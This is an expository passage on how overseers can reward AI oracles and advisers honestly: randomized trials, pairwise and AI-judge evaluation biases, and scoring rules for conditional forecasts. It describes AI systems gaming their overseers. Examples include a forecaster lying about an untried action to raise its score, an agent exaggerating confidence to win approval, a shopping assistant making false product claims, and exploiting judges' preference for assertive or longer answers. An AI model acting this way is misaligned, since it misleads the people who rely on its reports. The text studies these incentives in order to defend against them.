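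The easiest substitute is the average result of past projects. If that average is 7, the oracle earns 3 for naming A, −1 for B and −2 for C, so naming the best project still earns the highest score. A long-run average adds almost no noise, so the variance of the score stays close to s². The score is therefore more precise than one from a paired trial whenever r is below one half. But this method assumes that nothing has changed. If every project does 3 points better this year, every recommendation scores 3 points too high. Past projects are also a poor sample of the list, because somebody chose them for their promise.

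Another possibility is to have a model estimate what would have happened. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested models that generate video of a road from a car's recent footage and a planned path. In one example, the car follows its recorded path and a red car comes out of a side street. The model has to predict what the camera would have shown if the first car had accelerated. A real drive can't be repeated with a different action, so the researchers used a simulator, which can rerun the same scene. The red car would still have come out, but the model's video omitted it because the model had only the footage from before the red car appeared.

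Zhang and colleagues tested two models, and neither model's predictions matched the replayed scenes. The predictions improved substantially when the researchers also supplied the later footage. An overseer estimating how an unfunded project would have fared should likewise use anything learned since the decision, such as a discovery that would have made the project pointless. But the driving test is a very easy case, because it covers a short period in which other traffic doesn't react to the changed action. A research project lasts years, and other people respond to it. The oracle should not supply the estimate used to score it, since it would gain by making the alternative look bad.

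An overseer with many similar cases can randomly select which ones get a recommendation, as with the holdout sets for medical risk scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) uses this approach to test whether a computer-generated risk assessment improves a judge's decisions about cash bail. When the judge imposes bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done without bail.

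Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with an assessment and 100 without, and releases 80 from each group without bail. Of those released, 16 later offend in the group without assessments and 12 in the group with them. Because the groups were formed at random, they contain about the same number of people who would offend if released without bail, so the judge must have imposed bail on about four more of those people when given the assessments. The comparison shows this improvement even though the total number of such people is unknown.

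In the real trial, the assessments did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and Ben-Michael and Greiner found that replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made those decisions worse. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the wider evidence and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Such trials measure the combined effect of the advice and how people use it, so a perfect recommendation would show no effect if every judge ignored it.

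### AI advice in clinics and small businesses

Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant (Michigan Public, 2026). She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits an AI tool that checks her work and believes she would have missed the problem on any other day. She may be right, but nobody can observe how the same visit would have gone without the tool.

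The tool, AI Consult, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study by the clinic network Penda Health and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who rated the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. A randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 then examined patient outcomes. According to ReachMD, it assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Assigning clinicians instead of patients made sense because a clinician who learned something from the tool could apply it to the next patient.

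ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe and improved decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes. If the patients were divided evenly, treatment failed for about 107 with the tool and 97 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. According to epocrates, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest gains in a setting like this.

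So an overseer may learn very little from even a well-run comparison when bad outcomes are rare. Scoring the quality of decisions gives a clearer signal, but an oracle rewarded this way would learn to satisfy the physicians who rate the records, which might or might not benefit the patients.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares decisions the same clinicians make with and without AI advice, which reduces the effect of differences in skill between clinicians. Participants treat several written cases and get advice on all but one, which the researchers select at random. This design risks carry-over, since a clinician may apply something learned from earlier advice to the unaided case.

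Averages can also hide large effects. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a field experiment that gave randomly chosen Kenyan business owners a GPT-4 assistant. The experiment detected no average effect on revenue or profit. But the assistant made businesses that had been doing badly perform nearly 10 per cent worse, and it may have improved the performance of those that had been doing well by more than 15 per cent. The two groups of owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, and the difference seems to have come from which suggestions they chose to carry out.

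Holland warns that even a carefully estimated average effect may be irrelevant to a particular unit if effects vary widely. An oracle rewarded according to the average effect would have earned almost nothing for this advice and had no incentive to treat struggling businesses differently. Making separate comparisons among struggling businesses and among successful ones would reveal the difference, but each comparison would use fewer cases.

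## Judging two answers side by side

The overseers in the last section waited for two projects to finish before comparing them. They could instead read two answers side by side and pick the better one before anyone acts on either, which takes much less time and effort. Developers have trained many AI systems on such choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge samples of a system's output, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and those predictions become the system's reward.

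Raters could instead score each answer on its own, but Christiano explains in Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons* why this is hard. How good an answer seems depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have said, and a rater often has no sense of its quality in isolation. The scores must also be sensitive enough to reward small improvements and consistent enough that these aren't hidden by noise. A rater might give one answer 7 in the morning and a slightly better one 6 in the afternoon, a mistake that is less likely when the two are shown together.

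Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that a system could learn from comparisons that took people little time to make. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in three to five seconds. With 700 choices, simulated robots did nearly as well on eight tasks as robots trained on the true reward. With 900 choices, made in under an hour, one robot learned to do backflips.

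Christiano and colleagues say that people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, but they give no figures. In their tests with feedback computed from the true reward, comparisons worked much better than scores on the robotics tasks, where the size of the reward varied widely, and neither was consistently better on Atari games.

Comparing two answers also cancels out whatever they have in common, such as the difficulty of the question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, analysed four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 81 per cent of the variance in the reference scores, and differences between answers to the same prompt accounted for the other 19 per cent. Two answers to one prompt are therefore much more alike than two research projects usually are,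 so subtracting one score from the other removes more variation than it adds.

### What the scores leave open

To turn choices into a reward, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible under the logarithmic score. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters choose at random 10 per cent of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

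Adding the same constant c to both scores changes nothing, because

(r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) = r(a) − r(b).

When raters only compare answers to the same question, the scores for each question include their own unknown constant, which no number of comparisons can reveal. We can therefore use the scores to tell which answer is better, but not whether either is good.

Suppose a system is asked what year the First World War began and gives two answers, "1915" and "1941". Both are wrong, but 88 per cent of raters prefer "1915" because it is only a year out. The system is then asked who wrote *Hamlet* and answers "William Shakespeare" and "Shakespeare, I think". Again, 88 per cent prefer the first.

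| Question | Preferred answer | Other answer | Scores that fit equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the war | 1915 (wrong) | 1941 (wrong) | 2 and 0, or 102 and 100, or −98 and −100 |
| Author of *Hamlet* | William Shakespeare (right) | Shakespeare, I think (right) | 2 and 0, or 102 and 100, or −98 and −100 |

This is harmless if the system must give one of the two answers, since the constant doesn't affect which one scores higher. But it matters if the overseer wants to know whether to act on the answer. One remedy is to add "I don't know" to every comparison and fix its score at 0. If 73 per cent of raters prefer "I don't know" to "1915", then "1915" scores −1 and "1941" scores −3. When the answers are recommendations, "do nothing" can serve the same purpose.

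### People as judges

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways, collecting 3,750 ratings and 45,900 paired choices. Five experts judged each type of painting. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, asked 18 professional translators to mark errors in machine translations, either one at a time or two side by side. Their main results cover 220 Chinese passages and 104 English ones. On both measures of agreement in the table, 1 means the judges agree completely.

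| What the judges did | Measure | One at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked paintings | agreement (Kendall's W) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Judged translations from Chinese to English | agreement (Krippendorff's α) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Judged translations from English to German | agreement (Krippendorff's α) | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Marked an error that both translations shared, Chinese to English | marked in the same place | 27% | 68% |
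| Marked an error that both translations shared, English to German | marked in the same place | 45% | 79% |

Side-by-side judging did better throughout, but the gain in agreement was modest for translations. When the translators only picked the better translation, without marking errors, agreement was 0.24 for both language pairs, barely higher than for single translations. Much of the benefit seems to come from having to look for specific differences.

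Zhao and colleagues found that paired choices gave a more reliable order than ratings, but only the ratings showed where a painting stood on the scale from 1 to 5. They therefore took the order from the choices and set the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on.

People do not always repeat their own choices either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They chose the same answer 73.9 per cent of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6 per cent of the time when they had called it slightly better.

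### AI judges, and where single scores did better

Developers now often use AI models as judges, and the evidence on these judges is more divided. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, first by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and then by comparing the two directly. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested four open-weight models, first on pairs of equally good answers to 400 formatting instructions. On a second set of questions, they rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its content, and counted how often it then won.

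| Test | Single scores | Paired verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Landesberg: pairs judged equal | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Landesberg: share of the possible gain over random choice | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Tripathi and colleagues: equally good pairs judged equal | 85–93% | 2–7% |
| Tripathi and colleagues: verdict reversed by a change of style | about 9% | about 35% |

The two results are compatible. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so it often gave the same score to answers of different quality. The scores tied in 3,662 pairs where one answer was better according to the reference labels. Direct comparison nearly always picked a winner in these pairs, and the pick was right 78.5 per cent of the time. But a judge that almost always picks a winner will also pick one when the answers differ only in tone.

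Tripathi and colleagues found that single-answer scores resisted the influence of style, and coarse scoring probably explains only part of that. When one answer broke a formatting instruction and the other did not, both single-answer and paired grading usually identified the better answer. After they made the faulty answer more assertive, the paired verdicts became much less accurate, while the single scores hardly changed. Single-answer grading therefore looks safer when the overseer can state a definite criterion. An oracle rewarded by paired verdicts could get more reward by sounding sure of itself, and chatbots near the bottom of a ranking rose when Tripathi and colleagues made their answers more assertive.

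Length has a similar effect. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four AI judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. The longer summary won 74 per cent of the time. After the researchers made all summaries about a tenth of the article's length, the longer one won 57 per cent of the time.

Single scores can also require fewer judgements. Comparing every pair among four answers takes six judgements instead of four, and among ten answers it takes 45 instead of ten. When Landesberg held the judges to a fixed budget for choosing the best of four, comparing every pair did worse than single scores. The choice of judge may matter more than the method. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, single scores from GPT-5.2 captured 69 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 19 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, an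 older and weaker model.

### The order on the page

Swapping two answers can't change which one is better, so a judge that picks a different winner after the swap must be wrong in one of the two orders. Zarei and colleagues showed each of their judges 1,200 pairs in both orders. The verdict reversed in 24 per cent of pairs for the steadiest judge and 53 per cent for the least steady. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,312 judgements by four families of open-weight models, whose verdicts reversed in 55.4 per cent of swapped pairs.

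Random error alone can't produce a figure that high. If a judge picks answer a with probability p each time, whatever its position, the two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half, so a judge that reverses more often must be responding to position. Zarei and colleagues found that judges usually favoured the position next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders for 52 per cent of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders for 1 per cent.

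These summaries were similar in quality, and clearer differences would presumably produce fewer reversals. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, also chose closely matched answers for 29 tasks and asked two small OpenAI models for 50 verdicts on each task. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict. The models usually favoured one answer, even though their average scores for the two differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10.

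An overseer can show a judge every pair in both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins both times. Zarei and colleagues also let the judges call a pair equal and made them analyse each summary in writing first. Together these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent, but the judges then named a consistent winner in only 9 to 29 per cent of cases. Used alone, the option to call a pair equal often increased disagreement. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when an AI judge grades a single answer, its score can also depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores, and that averaging over about three random orders removes most of this effect.

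### Preferences that go round in a circle

Paired judging can also produce a cycle, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scoring each answer separately cannot, because numbers always have an order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a cycle may come from mixing several sensible rankings. For example, a judge might compare each pair on one of three qualities, picked at random each time.

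| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Answer A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. The favoured answer in each pair wins two times in three. No Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce this, because the score gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) add up to zero and so cannot all be positive. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts that each has a 50 per cent chance of winning any comparison.

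Christiano's essay proposes treating the comparisons as a game between two players, each of whom names an answer and wins if the judge prefers it. When three answers beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, the solution is to give each one a third of the time, since no single answer reliably beats that mixture.

Cycles seem to be a smaller problem than order effects. Tripathi and colleagues found them in 7.6 per cent of cases with a larger Llama 3 model as judge and 10.8 per cent with a smaller one. Zarei and colleagues found them in at most 1.7 per cent of triples, but they counted only triples in which every verdict survived the swap, and fewer than half did. According to *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), cycles are more common when the answers are close in quality and when the judge is weaker.

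### Consequences that no reader can see

These measurements all concern agreement, consistency or a match with reference labels, not what would have happened if somebody had acted on either answer. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) tested an AI judge against real outcomes, using 330 experiments in which companies had shown visitors two versions of a web page and recorded which sold more. The judge saw both versions and predicted the winner. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the outcomes was 0.14. For the experiments with a statistically significant winner, it was 0.11, which could be chance. Dooskin's company sells such a judge, so it would have benefited from a better result.

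Fifteen human experts did no better. They agreed with one another fairly well, at 0.53, but their agreement with the real outcomes was about zero. People can agree simply because they share beliefs about what makes a good page, so the higher agreement among people who judge side by side is weak evidence that they can foresee consequences. The research ideas in the last section also suggest that people's judgments can be poor predictions, since reviewers stopped rating the ideas highly once somebody had carried them out.

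An answer can also mislead the reader who judges it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on the choices of a simulated customer, who compared two conversations before learning how the purchase turned out. As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell below zero, which was worse than buying nothing. One assistant claimed that two products had a feature the customer needed when neither did. Comparing two conversations didn't prevent this problem, because a false claim made in only one of them still affects the comparison. The value became positive when the simulated customer saw the likely result of the purchase before choosing between the conversations.

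Judging answers before anyone acts on them helps an oracle's overseer because the reward is final before the answer is released, as it is for the answers people read from a counterfactual oracle. The oracle can therefore gain only through its effect on the judge. Liang and colleagues partly keep this advantage by using simulated outcomes that the assistant's claims cannot alter, but the reward is then only as good as the simulation.

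Reading two answers is enough to judge between them when everything that makes an answer good is on the page or easy to check, as with a proof or a translation. For a treatment, a research project or a sales page, the overseer needs to test real outcomes, at least for a random sample of the pairs. Suppose readers choose between 1,000 pairs of plans, and the overseer carries out both plans in 100 pairs picked at random. If the readers' favourite does better in 80 of the 100, reading is a fair substitute for testing the other 900. If it does better in 55, chance could easily explain the result, and the readers' choices are a poor basis for reward. This check is possible only when the overseer can try both plans.

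## Honest forecasts when only one option is tried

An overseer who can carry out only one plan can still ask an oracle what each plan would achieve. The answers are conditional forecasts, which state what will happen if the overseer takes a particular action. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which predicts global temperatures under several air pollution scenarios. The overseer also needs a decision rule, a fixed method of turning the forecasts into a choice. The simplest rule is to take the action with the best forecast.

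Only the chosen action has a result, so the overseer can score only that action's forecast. Because the forecasts determine which action the overseer takes, they also determine which forecast is scored. Grading that forecast with a proper scoring rule and ignoring the others therefore does not guarantee honest forecasts. An oracle can exploit this by giving a false forecast for an action so that the overseer never tries it.

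### A lie that no outcome exposes

The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm described the problem in 2010. Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and the overseer uses the logarithmic score. If the oracle reports both numbers honestly, the overseer takes the better action and the oracle's expected score is ln 0.5, or about −0.693. If it reports 0.2 for the better action, the overseer takes the worse one. The oracle's forecast for that action was an honest 0.25, and the expected score is

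0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 ≈ −0.562.

The lie improves the oracle's score and halves the overseer's chance of success. The overseer can't detect the lie from the results, because the chosen action succeeds a quarter of the time, as forecast. The quadratic score creates the same incentive to lie. In a version that Boeken and colleagues work through, an honest forecast scores −0.25 and the lie scores about −0.19.

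The oracle scores higher with the worse action because that action's result is easier to predict. If an action were certain to fail, an honest forecast of failure would earn a perfect score.

Both of these scoring rules are symmetric, so swapping the labels of the outcomes leaves the score unchanged. A 90 per cent forecast of success scores the same when the action succeeds as a 90 per cent forecast of failure does when it fails. Othman and Sandholm proved that an overseer who uses a symmetric rule and always takes the best-looking action can't be sure of getting the action they prefer, a result that *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) restates. With two outcomes, this is because honest forecasts of 0.25 and 0.75 have the same expected score, and an honest forecast of 0.5 has the lowest. So if the best action has an even chance of success, the oracle would expect a higher score with any worse one.

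An asymmetric rule, such as the counterfactual oracle's 2oF − o², can remove this temptation. Here F is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and o is the forecast for the chosen action. If the chance of success is m, an honest forecast has an expected score of m², which is 0.25 for the better action and 0.0625 for the worse one. The oracle now gains by getting the better action chosen and by forecasting it correctly, but it can report any number below 0.5 for the other action without lowering its score. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) credits Othman and Sandholm with earlier finding rules with these properties for decisions with one good and one bad outcome.

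Asymmetric scoring doesn't help when forecasters are rewarded for improving on somebody else's forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B. An expert believes that the true figures are 70 and 80. Correcting A's forecast earns the expert 0.01 on average under the quadratic score, but only if the manager hires A. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, whose forecast the expert can't improve, so the expert earns nothing. By claiming that B is incompetent, the expert gets A hired and earns the 0.01, but the project's chance of finishing on time falls from 80 to 70 per cent. The rule 2oF − o² gives the same result, because it differs from the quadratic score only by a term that cancels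 when one forecast's score is subtracted from another's.

### Giving every action a chance

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is for the overseer to choose partly at random. Their decision rule has full support, which means that every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts. The overseer then divides the score by the chance that the chosen action had. Let d be the probability of taking an action, and let s be the expected ordinary score of its forecast if the overseer does take it. That action contributes

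d × (s / d) = s

to the oracle's expected reward. The probability cancels for every action, so the total is the sum of the expected scores of all the forecasts. The oracle would expect the same reward if the overseer could try every action and score every forecast. It can still influence the overseer's choice, but it gains nothing by doing so.

Chen and colleagues compare the overseer to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to count, students will neglect the others. If every question has some chance of being picked, and the assistant divides the graded question's mark by that question's chance, each student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had graded everything.

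Suppose the overseer takes the better-looking action 95 per cent of the time and the other action 5 per cent of the time. In the example with chances of 0.5 and 0.25, the expected logarithmic scores are as follows.

| Overseer's method | Honest forecasts | Reporting 0.2 for the better action |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the better-looking action, ordinary score | −0.693 | −0.562 |
| 5% exploration, ordinary score | −0.687 | −0.580 |
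| 5% exploration, score divided by the action's chance | −1.255 | −1.479 |

With exploration alone, lying still scores higher than honesty, because the false forecast counts in only one episode in twenty. Dividing the score in that episode by 0.05 multiplies it by 20, which makes up for how rarely the forecast counts.

No scoring rule can give the oracle a strict incentive to be honest about every action unless the decision rule gives every action some chance of being chosen (full support). If two oracles hold the same beliefs except about an action the overseer will never take, any set of forecasts has the same expected score for both. The same forecasts are therefore best for both, even though their honest forecasts differ. Chen and colleagues add that there are some technical exceptions when a single expert supplies all the forecasts, but they think these are unlikely to be useful in practice.

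### The price of exploration

With 5 per cent exploration, the chance of success in the example is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.4875. The overseer loses 0.0125, or one success in every 80 episodes. That may be acceptable when a failure means a lost sale, but some actions are too harmful to take even one time in twenty.

The oracle also has to believe that the overseer will follow the random draw. In the hiring example, the manager must be willing to hire the slower developer now and then, which Chen and colleagues call "simply not credible behavior". If the oracle expects the manager to ignore the draw whenever it selects the weaker candidate, it expects its forecast for that candidate never to be scored, and it again has an incentive to forecast dishonestly. The hospital that refused to test some treatments after an erasure had the same problem.

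The overseer has some freedom in setting the probabilities. They can read the forecasts first, then choose any probabilities above zero and divide the scores by them, provided the oracle expects them to do this. They can also make exploration very rare. If they explore in one episode in a thousand, the loss in the example falls to 0.00025, but the score in that episode is multiplied by a thousand. Chen and colleagues show that the largest possible payment grows without limit as the chance of any action approaches zero.

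They also explain how to fit exploration to a budget. If a forecast can earn at most $1,000 before weighting and the overseer can pay at most $20,000, every action needs at least a 1,000/20,000, or 5 per cent, chance of being chosen. With 20 actions the choice would be completely random, and with more than 20 the budget would be too small.

Even if the money is only a number in a computer, large weights make the scores noisy. With 5 per cent exploration, an honest oracle in the example scores about −0.7 in 95 episodes out of 100. In the other five it scores −5.8 if the action fails and −27.7 if it succeeds. The standard deviation is about 3.1, while lying lowers the average score by only 0.22. That difference would take roughly 800 episodes to reach twice the standard error of the average score, so an oracle that learns from its scores would be slow to learn that honesty scores better. The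 proof also assumes a forecaster that cares only about its average score. One that disliked risk might distort its forecasts to avoid the rare, large penalties.

### Paying for the result

The overseer can avoid random choices by asking the AI for a recommendation, following it and rewarding the AI according to the result. Chen and colleagues describe a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. It offers an expert a percentage of the profit, so the expert earns more by naming the more profitable investment.

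Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable payment rule exists exactly when a convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent the overseer's preferences. An overseer who gives each outcome a numerical value and wants the highest average meets this condition, but one who prefers a random mixture of two options to either option alone does not. For example, a hospital might think it fairer to toss a coin between two equally sick patients than to choose one outright. No payment rule of this kind would reliably get an expert to recommend the coin toss.

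Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, ask what else the overseer can learn from such an expert. They describe the payment as selling the expert shares in the project at rising prices. Suppose a whole share pays 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. The price equals the fraction of a share the expert already holds, so it starts at zero and reaches 0.5 at half a share. An expert that recommends the action with a 0.5 chance of success buys until the price reaches 0.5, the expected value of a share. It pays 0.125 for half a share and expects to get 0.25 back, for an expected profit of 0.125. If it recommended the action with a 0.25 chance, it would buy a quarter of a share and expect a profit of about 0.031. The expert therefore recommends the better action, and the overseer can infer from the size of its purchase how likely success is. The expert's profit is half the asymmetric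 rule 2oF − o².

The overseer can't use such a rule to learn much more. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from the recommendation, the rule can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the overseer. Suppose one rescue plan is sure to save 50 people, and another is equally likely to save 100 or nobody. If utility is the number of people saved, the oracle earns the same on average for either plan and has no incentive to reveal which kind it has recommended. An extra reward for predicting the exact number would favour the first plan, and if that reward were large enough, the oracle would recommend the first plan even when the second would save more people on average.

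The overseer must therefore write down a utility function before asking, including any aversion to risk, because an oracle rewarded this way will ignore anything the function omits. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that when several experts advise on one decision, a proper scheme generally can't let any of them profit from the project's failure, so it must forbid short-selling. It also can't reward experts according to how much they change the overseer's mind.

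A more basic objection is that a share in the result gives an AI oracle a stake in what happens after people read its answer. Erasure was meant to remove that stake. Chen and colleagues assume that experts can affect the future only by influencing the overseer's choice of action, which is often reasonable for a paid consultant. But a very capable oracle might recommend an action that deceives the people who measure the result, or that gives the oracle a way to raise its own reward. Rewarding results gives the oracle an incentive to raise the overseer's measurement, which is safe only if that measurement is very hard to corrupt.

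### When a correct forecast exists but still doesn't pay

Conditional forecasts solve one of the problems with self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. No single forecast could be correct in the Covid example, so Boeken and colleagues ask for two: the probability of a wave without distancing and the probability with it. The correct answers are 1 and 0, whatever the officials do after reading them.

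Boeken and colleagues call such a target forecast-invariant. If Y is the outcome, A the action and F the forecast, the condition is

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

where do(F) means that somebody issues the forecast F. Once the action is known, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. It fails if members of the public hear the forecast and stay at home without an order. It can also fail if officials impose distancing because of private reports about a dangerous new variant, since the variant affects the number of cases too. If all we know is which variables influence which, Boeken and colleagues prove that forecast-invariance is exactly what guarantees that a correct forecast exists.

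A correct forecast may still not have the highest expected score. They give the example of a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. The forecaster announces a terrible jam there, so every driver takes Route B, where traffic is easier to predict, and nobody finds out that Route A would have been clear. A forecaster can even gain by falsifying the forecast for the chosen action, if every nearly correct set of forecasts would lead the overseer to an action with an unpredictable result. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules fail in general even when the target is forecast-invariant and every action has some chance of being chosen, as in the middle row of the table above.

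They offer two repairs, besides noting that forecasters could compete against each other. One repair is to pay mainly for the result and add a small bonus for accuracy. If U is the overseer's utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and S is a proper score on the same scale, the reward is

U + Δ × S

where Δ is smaller than the gap in expected utility between any two actions. In the running example the gap is 0.25, so Δ could be 0.2. Let U be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let S be 1 minus the squared error. An honest oracle expects 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. Steering the overseer to the worse action would earn about 0.41, since the bonus is too small to make up for the lower chance of success. If the oracle recommended the better action but exaggerated its chance as 0.8, it would earn about 0.63.

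This is consistent with the result that an overseer can learn only the expected utility, because Boeken and colleagues also assume that the overseer knows in advance that no two actions are nearly as good as each other. They suggest that this might hold for a bold marketing campaign or a risky operation, where the choice matters a great deal. The oracle still has a stake in the outcome, so the objection to shares applies here too.

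The other repair removes the advantage of predictable actions. If an action succeeds with probability q and the oracle forecasts p, the expected quadratic score is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q), and the second term is what makes steering worthwhile. The overseer would like to penalise the oracle only for (p − q)², but doesn't know q. If the overseer makes the same kind of decision many times, they can estimate this penalty from the results. Suppose they take an action n times and it succeeds in a fraction h of them. The estimate is

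(h − p)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in h. For example, if a clinic gives 20 patients a treatment with a forecast of 0.5 and 11 of them recover, h is 0.55 and the estimated penalty is 0.0025 − 0.0130 = −0.0105. A single estimate can be negative, but the average over many groups of patients approaches the true squared error.

An honest oracle's expected penalty is now zero whichever action the overseer takes, so it gains nothing from an easier one. But a false forecast for an action that nobody takes also carries no penalty, so the overseer still needs some exploration to give the oracle a positive reason to be honest about every action. The overseer doesn't have to multiply rare scores by 20, though. Unlike the bonus for accuracy, this penalty gives the oracle no stake in success. Its main limitation is that it needs at least two cases for each action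 taken, and many more for a precise estimate, so it doesn't work for a decision made only once.

### Reports that also win approval

So far, the overseer's decision has mattered to the oracle only through its score. An AI agent that reports its confidence before asking for permission to act probably also prefers to get that permission. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an agent that earns a proper score for its report and also values approval. It proves that, unless approval is worth too much to the agent, the overseer's best approval rule gives the agent a reason to exaggerate. The overseer wants to approve good proposals and refuse bad ones, and a sharp division between them makes it valuable for the agent to land on the approved side.

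The overseer can allow for the exaggeration instead of preventing it. Suppose a successful action is worth 10 to the overseer, a failed one is worth −10, and refusing permission is worth 0. The overseer should then approve any action with at least a 50 per cent chance of success. Under the quadratic score, an agent that believes the chance of success is p but reports r loses (r − p)² on average. If approval is worth 0.04 to the agent, it will exaggerate by up to 0.2 to get it.

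If the overseer approves every report of 0.5 or more, agents with beliefs as low as 0.3 will report 0.5 to get approval. If the overseer raises the threshold to 0.7, an agent that believes 0.6 will report 0.7, since this lowers its expected score by only 0.01. For an agent that believes 0.4, the same report would lower it by 0.09, which is more than approval is worth. The overseer then approves exactly the agents with beliefs of at least 0.5, although many of them overstate their beliefs. Lovén and Tarkoma show that such a threshold exists for every strictly proper score, as long as approval isn't worth too much. In this example the limit is 0.25, because above that an agent with a belief just under 0.5 would gain even by claiming certainty.

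To set the bar, the overseer must know how much the agent values approval relative to its score, which would be hard to determine for a trained AI system. The model also assumes that the agent receives its score whether or not the overseer approves. If a refused action has no result, the overseer can't score the report, and the problem Othman and Sandholm identified arises again.

### Keeping advisers away from the answer key

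All these schemes assume that the overseer can determine the result independently. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, considers cases where this is only partly true. In the paper's main example, a company wants to move a software system to new machines, and several providers submit plans and forecasts. If a single language model read the proposals, chose a provider, decided whether the work succeeded and set the payments, a persuasive proposal might influence both the choice of provider and the later verdict.

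Della Penna's remedy, settlement factorization, lets a provider's proposal influence the decision but requires the verdict that determines the provider's payment to come from other evidence, such as hidden tests, records of the work or a later audit. A counterfactual oracle meets a stricter version of this requirement, since in a scored episode its answer can't influence the decision either.

The separation will rarely be perfect, and Della Penna calculates how much leakage an honest scheme can tolerate. Let ε be the most that an adviser's own report can change the probability of any verdict, and L the most that a change of verdict can alter the payment. Let m be the amount by which honesty would beat the best lie if there were no leakage, and D the value to the adviser of influencing the decision for outside reasons. Honesty is still the best policy if

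m > D + 2Lε.

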